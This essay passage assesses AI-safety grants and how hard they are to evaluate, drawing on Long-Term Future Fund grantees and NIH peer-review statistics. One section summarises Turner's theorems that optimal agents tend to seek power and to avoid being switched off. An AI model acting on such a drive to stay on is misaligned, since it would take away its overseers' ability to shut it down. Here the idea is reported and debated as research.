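
In their report on the eleven months to March 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund's managers (Zhang and colleagues) also describe what several grantees did with the money. Gabriel Mukobi, whose master's degree the fund supported, produced several publications, got into four of the six doctoral programmes he applied to and graduated early, so he didn't need the whole grant. Joshua Clymer finished the experiment that had cost the fund $1,500. He found that models trained to follow instructions on easy tasks don't naturally do so on hard ones, even when they have very probably learned the answer.

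Mukobi's outcome shows that the fund chose a capable student, as its managers had predicted. It will take much longer to find out whether he reduces the risk from AI. Clymer's result is easier to credit to the grant because the question was narrow and either answer would have been informative.

In a third case, Logan Smith received $40,000 to build language-model tools for alignment researchers, according to the grant's short description. The report credits him with work on sparse autoencoders, a method for separating a neural network's internal activity into features that people can interpret. Linchuan Zhang thought independent researchers' and Anthropic's work on this method was among the most meaningful progress in AI safety in 2023. A senior figure in the field read a draft and objected strongly, arguing that the independent work had not settled anything. Anthropic, in this person's view,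 had published similar work at about the same time, with enough evidence to make it worth extending. Zhang found the objection plausible but lacked the technical knowledge to judge it.

A year after the grant, two informed people disagreed about whether it had paid for a major advance or a less convincing version of someone else's. If Anthropic would have published the same idea anyway, the grant may have added little to the field's knowledge, even if the work was good. It could still have been worth the money as training, since Zhang believed Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers the fund had supported in this area.

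The report also covers Miles, whose typical video now gets 100,000 to 200,000 views. The managers thought his other projects, such as a large online collection of answers about AI safety, were less successful than the videos, although much of the evidence was private. The grant's main evaluator still considered those projects significantly more valuable than the fund's marginal grants. After Miles had received five years of support, the managers cited his audience size and the satisfaction of researchers whose ideas he explains, but they did not report how many people had taken up safety work because of him.

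### An outside check on the fund

In *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, Giving What We Can, which advises donors on where to give, evaluated the Long-Term Future Fund as a whole and recommended it. It judged that the fund had good applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them, and plenty of room for more money. It knew of no clearly better option for donors who wanted to reduce global catastrophic risks. It wanted the fund to reply to applicants faster and to record more, better and more varied reasons for its grants. Outsiders usually regard this fund as the one that explains its decisions best, so the criticism suggests that its internal records were much thinner than its best published write-ups.

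This was mainly an evaluation of how the fund worked. The team spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation, including planning and correspondence, which is too little time to trace what hundreds of grants had produced. In *Evaluation report*, the companion report on Longview Philanthropy's fund, Townsend (2023) explains that judging grants was difficult because experts often disagree about whether a given grant is even positive, the evaluators had little expertise in the area, and they could see only some of the relevant documents. He thought Longview's procedures had less room for improvement than the Long-Term Future Fund's, but he did not conclude that Longview made better grants. The evaluators found no clear reason to prefer either fund and split their money equally between them.

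Townsend made one small check on results, for a grant Longview had made several years earlier. He compared Longview's forecasts with public information and found that the grantee had performed at or above the level the forecasts implied. Longview had not comprehensively checked those forecasts, and it said it now verified forecasts only when it renewed a grant.

Giving What We Can never repeated its evaluation of the Long-Term Future Fund. Its 2025 round covered two health and wellbeing organisations, and Giving What We Can (2025) listed the fund among its next priorities. By the following summer the fund was closing. According to Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds*, the evaluation doesn't apply to the fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has different managers and a slightly different purpose. The charity expects to evaluate the successor in early 2027, once there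 are grants to review.

### What Alex Turner's grants led to

Alex Turner's work is unusually easy to follow because he has written several candid accounts of it. When Habryka recommended Turner's first grant from the Long-Term Future Fund in 2019, he doubted the research but trusted the way Turner worked.

Turner took the doubts seriously. In *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* he quoted Habryka's rationale, asked other researchers to explain their scepticism and spent five minutes listing his own objections. These included that measuring an AI system's impact might not help anyone teach it what people value, and that developers under competitive pressure might leave out a safety measure that slowed their systems down. He also noted that if people could build powerful AI but not align it, one developer who set the impact limit too loosely could cause a disaster. Prompting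 this kind of scrutiny is a real benefit of publishing a funder's doubts, though Turner continued the research until 2022.

In 2020 Turner showed that the method also worked in larger tests, where it could make an agent in a complicated simulated world avoid side effects that nobody had specifically penalised. Looking back on his doctorate in 2022, he was still proud of that result, but he called the method "pointless" for aligning AI systems as capable as people and wished he had stopped working on impact measures much earlier.

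His doctorate also produced a mathematical theory of power-seeking. He defined an agent's power in a situation *s* as

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V\**(*s*) − *R*(*s*)],

where *R* is a reward function drawn at random from many possible ones, *V\** is the most total reward an agent could expect from *s* onwards, E is the average over those reward functions, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An agent has a lot of power if it could do well at many different goals. An agent that somebody has switched off has very little.

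Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that in environments with certain symmetries, the best strategy for most reward functions keeps options open. In a simplified case, an agent can end up in one of four states, one of which is being switched off. If its goal is a random ranking of the four, being switched off comes first a quarter of the time, so three goals in four give the agent a reason to stay on.

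The paper earned a spotlight at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, but by October 2024 Turner sometimes fantasised about retracting it. The theorems treat reward as the agent's goal, but training a system with rewards doesn't necessarily produce a system that wants reward. Turner also feared that readers would take a result about perfect strategies as a prediction about trained systems. He thought a 2022 follow-up paper was more likely to apply to realistic systems because it dropped the assumption of perfect strategies.

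Others have kept debating what the theorems mean. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad examined whether they support the claim that AI may soon threaten humanity's existence. A close colleague of Turner's disagreed with his regrets about the power-seeking work, though both understood the paper thoroughly and had given up on impact measures. The colleague thought people might build on the work to design safer systems, and had often used the paper to explain the problem to machine-learning specialists.

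Turner's best-known later work began in January 2023, the month he was awarded his $220,000 grant. While studying a small network that steers a simulated mouse through a maze towards cheese, he found that he could make the mouse ignore the cheese by subtracting a certain pattern from the network's internal activity. He had seen the technique work in only a few mazes when he gave a 60% chance that it would be important for language models. He and his team then steered a language model using the difference between its internal responses to contrasting words, such as "Love" and "Hate". Dozens of papers by other researchers followed. But Turner and a colleague at Google DeepMind failed when they tried to use the technique to raise the Gemini model's benchmark scores.

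Habryka's 2019 rationale was partly right. He expected little from impact measures, and Turner came to agree. He bet on Turner himself, who went on to produce work that many researchers found useful and now works on alignment at Google DeepMind. But some of Habryka's evidence for that bet now looks weaker. He was impressed that Turner had worked through a long series of mathematics textbooks. In 2022, Turner listed trying to catch up with other thinkers in this way among his mistakes, although he was also proud of the mathematics he had learned. Turner also recalled being ready to risk expulsion from his doctoral programme to work on AI safety, so he might well have stayed in the field without the grant. In that case, the money mainly gave him more time for research.

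The published rationale for the 2023 grant can't be used to test anyone's foresight. ARM Fund's *Alexander Turner* cites Turner's excellent track record, including "steering models via activation engineering", to justify an award dated 1 January 2023, but Turner says he discovered the technique that month. The ARM Fund launched only in December 2023, so somebody probably wrote or revised the text after the results were known. Comparing the rationale with Turner's later work would therefore make it look misleadingly like an accurate prediction.

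### Why successful grants are not enough

Turner, Miles and the 23 grantees Sempere reviewed all received funding, which limits what we can learn from them. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all applicants have a strong record, half have a strong idea, and the two are independent. A fund supports everyone who has at least one of these strengths, and each strength raises the chance of success.

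| Record | Idea | Share of applicants | Chance of success | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 25% | 70% | Funded |
| Strong | Weak | 25% | 30% | Funded |
| Weak | Strong | 25% | 50% | Funded |
| Weak | Weak | 25% | 10% | Refused |

Among all applicants, people with a strong track record would succeed 50% of the time and those with a weak one 30%, so track record is a useful guide. But among grantees, only half of the people with a strong record have a strong idea, while everyone with a weak record has a strong idea, because the fund would otherwise have refused them. Both groups of grantees therefore succeed 50% of the time. An evaluator who looked only at the fund's grants would conclude that track record doesn't matter, stop using it, and make worse grants.

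Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. It affects every criterion a fund uses, and the better a fund applies its criteria, the harder it becomes to see that they work. The true advantage of experience could therefore be larger than Sempere found, if the fund demanded better ideas from newcomers to compensate for their inexperience. But experienced people are also more visible, which makes their advantage look larger, and nobody knows which effect is bigger.

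Selection can hide how well a criterion predicts success, even when there is only one criterion. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) describes a screening test for trainee pilots. Across all applicants, the correlation between test scores and completing the training was 0.64. Among the 13% with the best scores, it was only 0.18. Someone who saw only that top group would have thought the test almost useless, because the people who would have failed were missing.

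To find out whether a criterion works, an evaluator needs to know what happened to the applicants the fund refused. Some find money elsewhere and do the project, but they are also a selected group, because another funder chose them. Others never start, so there is no project to judge. Lindner and Nakamura concluded that a proper test would require funding projects chosen at random from the whole range of applications. No alignment funder has published such a test, or even a systematic follow-up of the applicants it refused.

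### Do review scores predict results in medicine?

Medical research has far more data. Reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) give each serious application a score, which the agency converts into a percentile. Lower percentiles are better, so an application at the 10th percentile did as well as or better than about 90% of the others.

In *Big names or big ideas*, Li and Agha (2015) compared these scores with the publications, citations and patents from more than 130,000 grants (1980 to 2008). Agha explained in Boston University's *Does Peer Review Really Work?* that they wanted to test a criticism that reviewers can weed out weak proposals but can't recognise path-breaking ones. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, according to the abstract reprinted in beSpacific's *Big names or big ideas*. Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds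 value in peer-reviewed research* reports that with each 10-point drop in score, a grant was 19% less likely to produce a high-impact publication and 14% less likely to produce a patent.

These associations held after Li and Agha controlled for each scientist's earlier publications and grants, institution, career stage and degrees. The reviewers seem to have found useful information in the proposals that wasn't in the scientists' CVs. This is encouraging evidence that reading proposals is worth the time for alignment funders, who rely heavily on track records.

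Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better, because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within that group:

- the score accounted for about 1% of the variation in citations
- if somebody picked one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant had the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss
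- 17% of the grants with the best possible score produced no citations at all

They did find that grants at the 2nd percentile or better earned more citations than the rest. Between the 3rd and 20th percentiles, they thought reviewers could hardly tell good projects from less good ones. They suggested that reviewers only identify the top 20% of applications and that the agency choose among these at random or by its own priorities.

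Lindner and Nakamura, who worked at the NIH centre that manages most of these reviews, think studies of this kind can't settle the matter. In a set of 39,337 applications from 2007 and 2008, 97% of the funded ones scored at the 30th percentile or better, so the range was as narrow as in the pilot example. About 15% of awards went to applications the agency picked ahead of better-scoring ones, presumably for good reasons. The agency also negotiated changes before paying, and changed the budgets and durations of the worse-scoring projects the most. A grant with a mediocre score may therefore have succeeded because somebody fixed the problems that lowered its score.

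This objection is strong against the claim that peer review doesn't work, but weaker against Fang and colleagues' narrower claim, because a funder with money for only the best tenth of applications has to choose within the narrow range. Alignment funders are in a similar position near their funding bars, where most of the difficult decisions are.

Both sides rely on citations, or at least argue about them, but Lindner and Nakamura consider citations a poor measure of scientific value. Scientists often cite papers because they support an argument, and even papers with more than 1,000 citations often turn out to be wrong. Turner's power-seeking paper is a warning for alignment funders because it has the marks of success that a citation-based study would count, yet Turner worries that it misleads people.

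The two analyses of the NIH data conflict less than they seem to. Fang and colleagues found that grants had about 9.6 fewer citations for each percentile point worse they scored. A grant at the 5th percentile would therefore average about 96 more citations than one at the 15th, which is a lot when half of the grants had fewer than 128. Part of this may be an artefact, since newer grants tended to have both better scores and more citations. But average citations can differ considerably between scores even if a score is almost useless for predicting how any one grant will do, because citations vary enormously for other reasons. *Research Funding*, an essay in favour of a modified lottery, cites the reanalysis as evidence that differences in *median* productivity were trivial, but the median grant matters much less to a funder who hopes for a few huge successes.

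Suppose evaluators sort grants into two equal groups. In the group they prefer, 2% of grants produce a success worth 100 units, and in the other group 1% do. All the other grants produce nothing. The average value is 2 units in the first group and 1 in the second. A fund that picked grants at random from both groups would average 1.5 units, so following the evaluators' judgement achieves a third more with the same money. Yet that judgement explains only

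0.25 / 147.75 ≈ 0.17%

of the variation in results, where 0.25 is the variance between the groups and 147.75 is the total. By the standard that Fang and colleagues applied, this valuable judgement would look worthless.

The difference would also be very hard to detect. A researcher would need the results of about 2,300 grants from each group to have an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance threshold. The Long-Term Future Fund has made a little over 820 grants in total.
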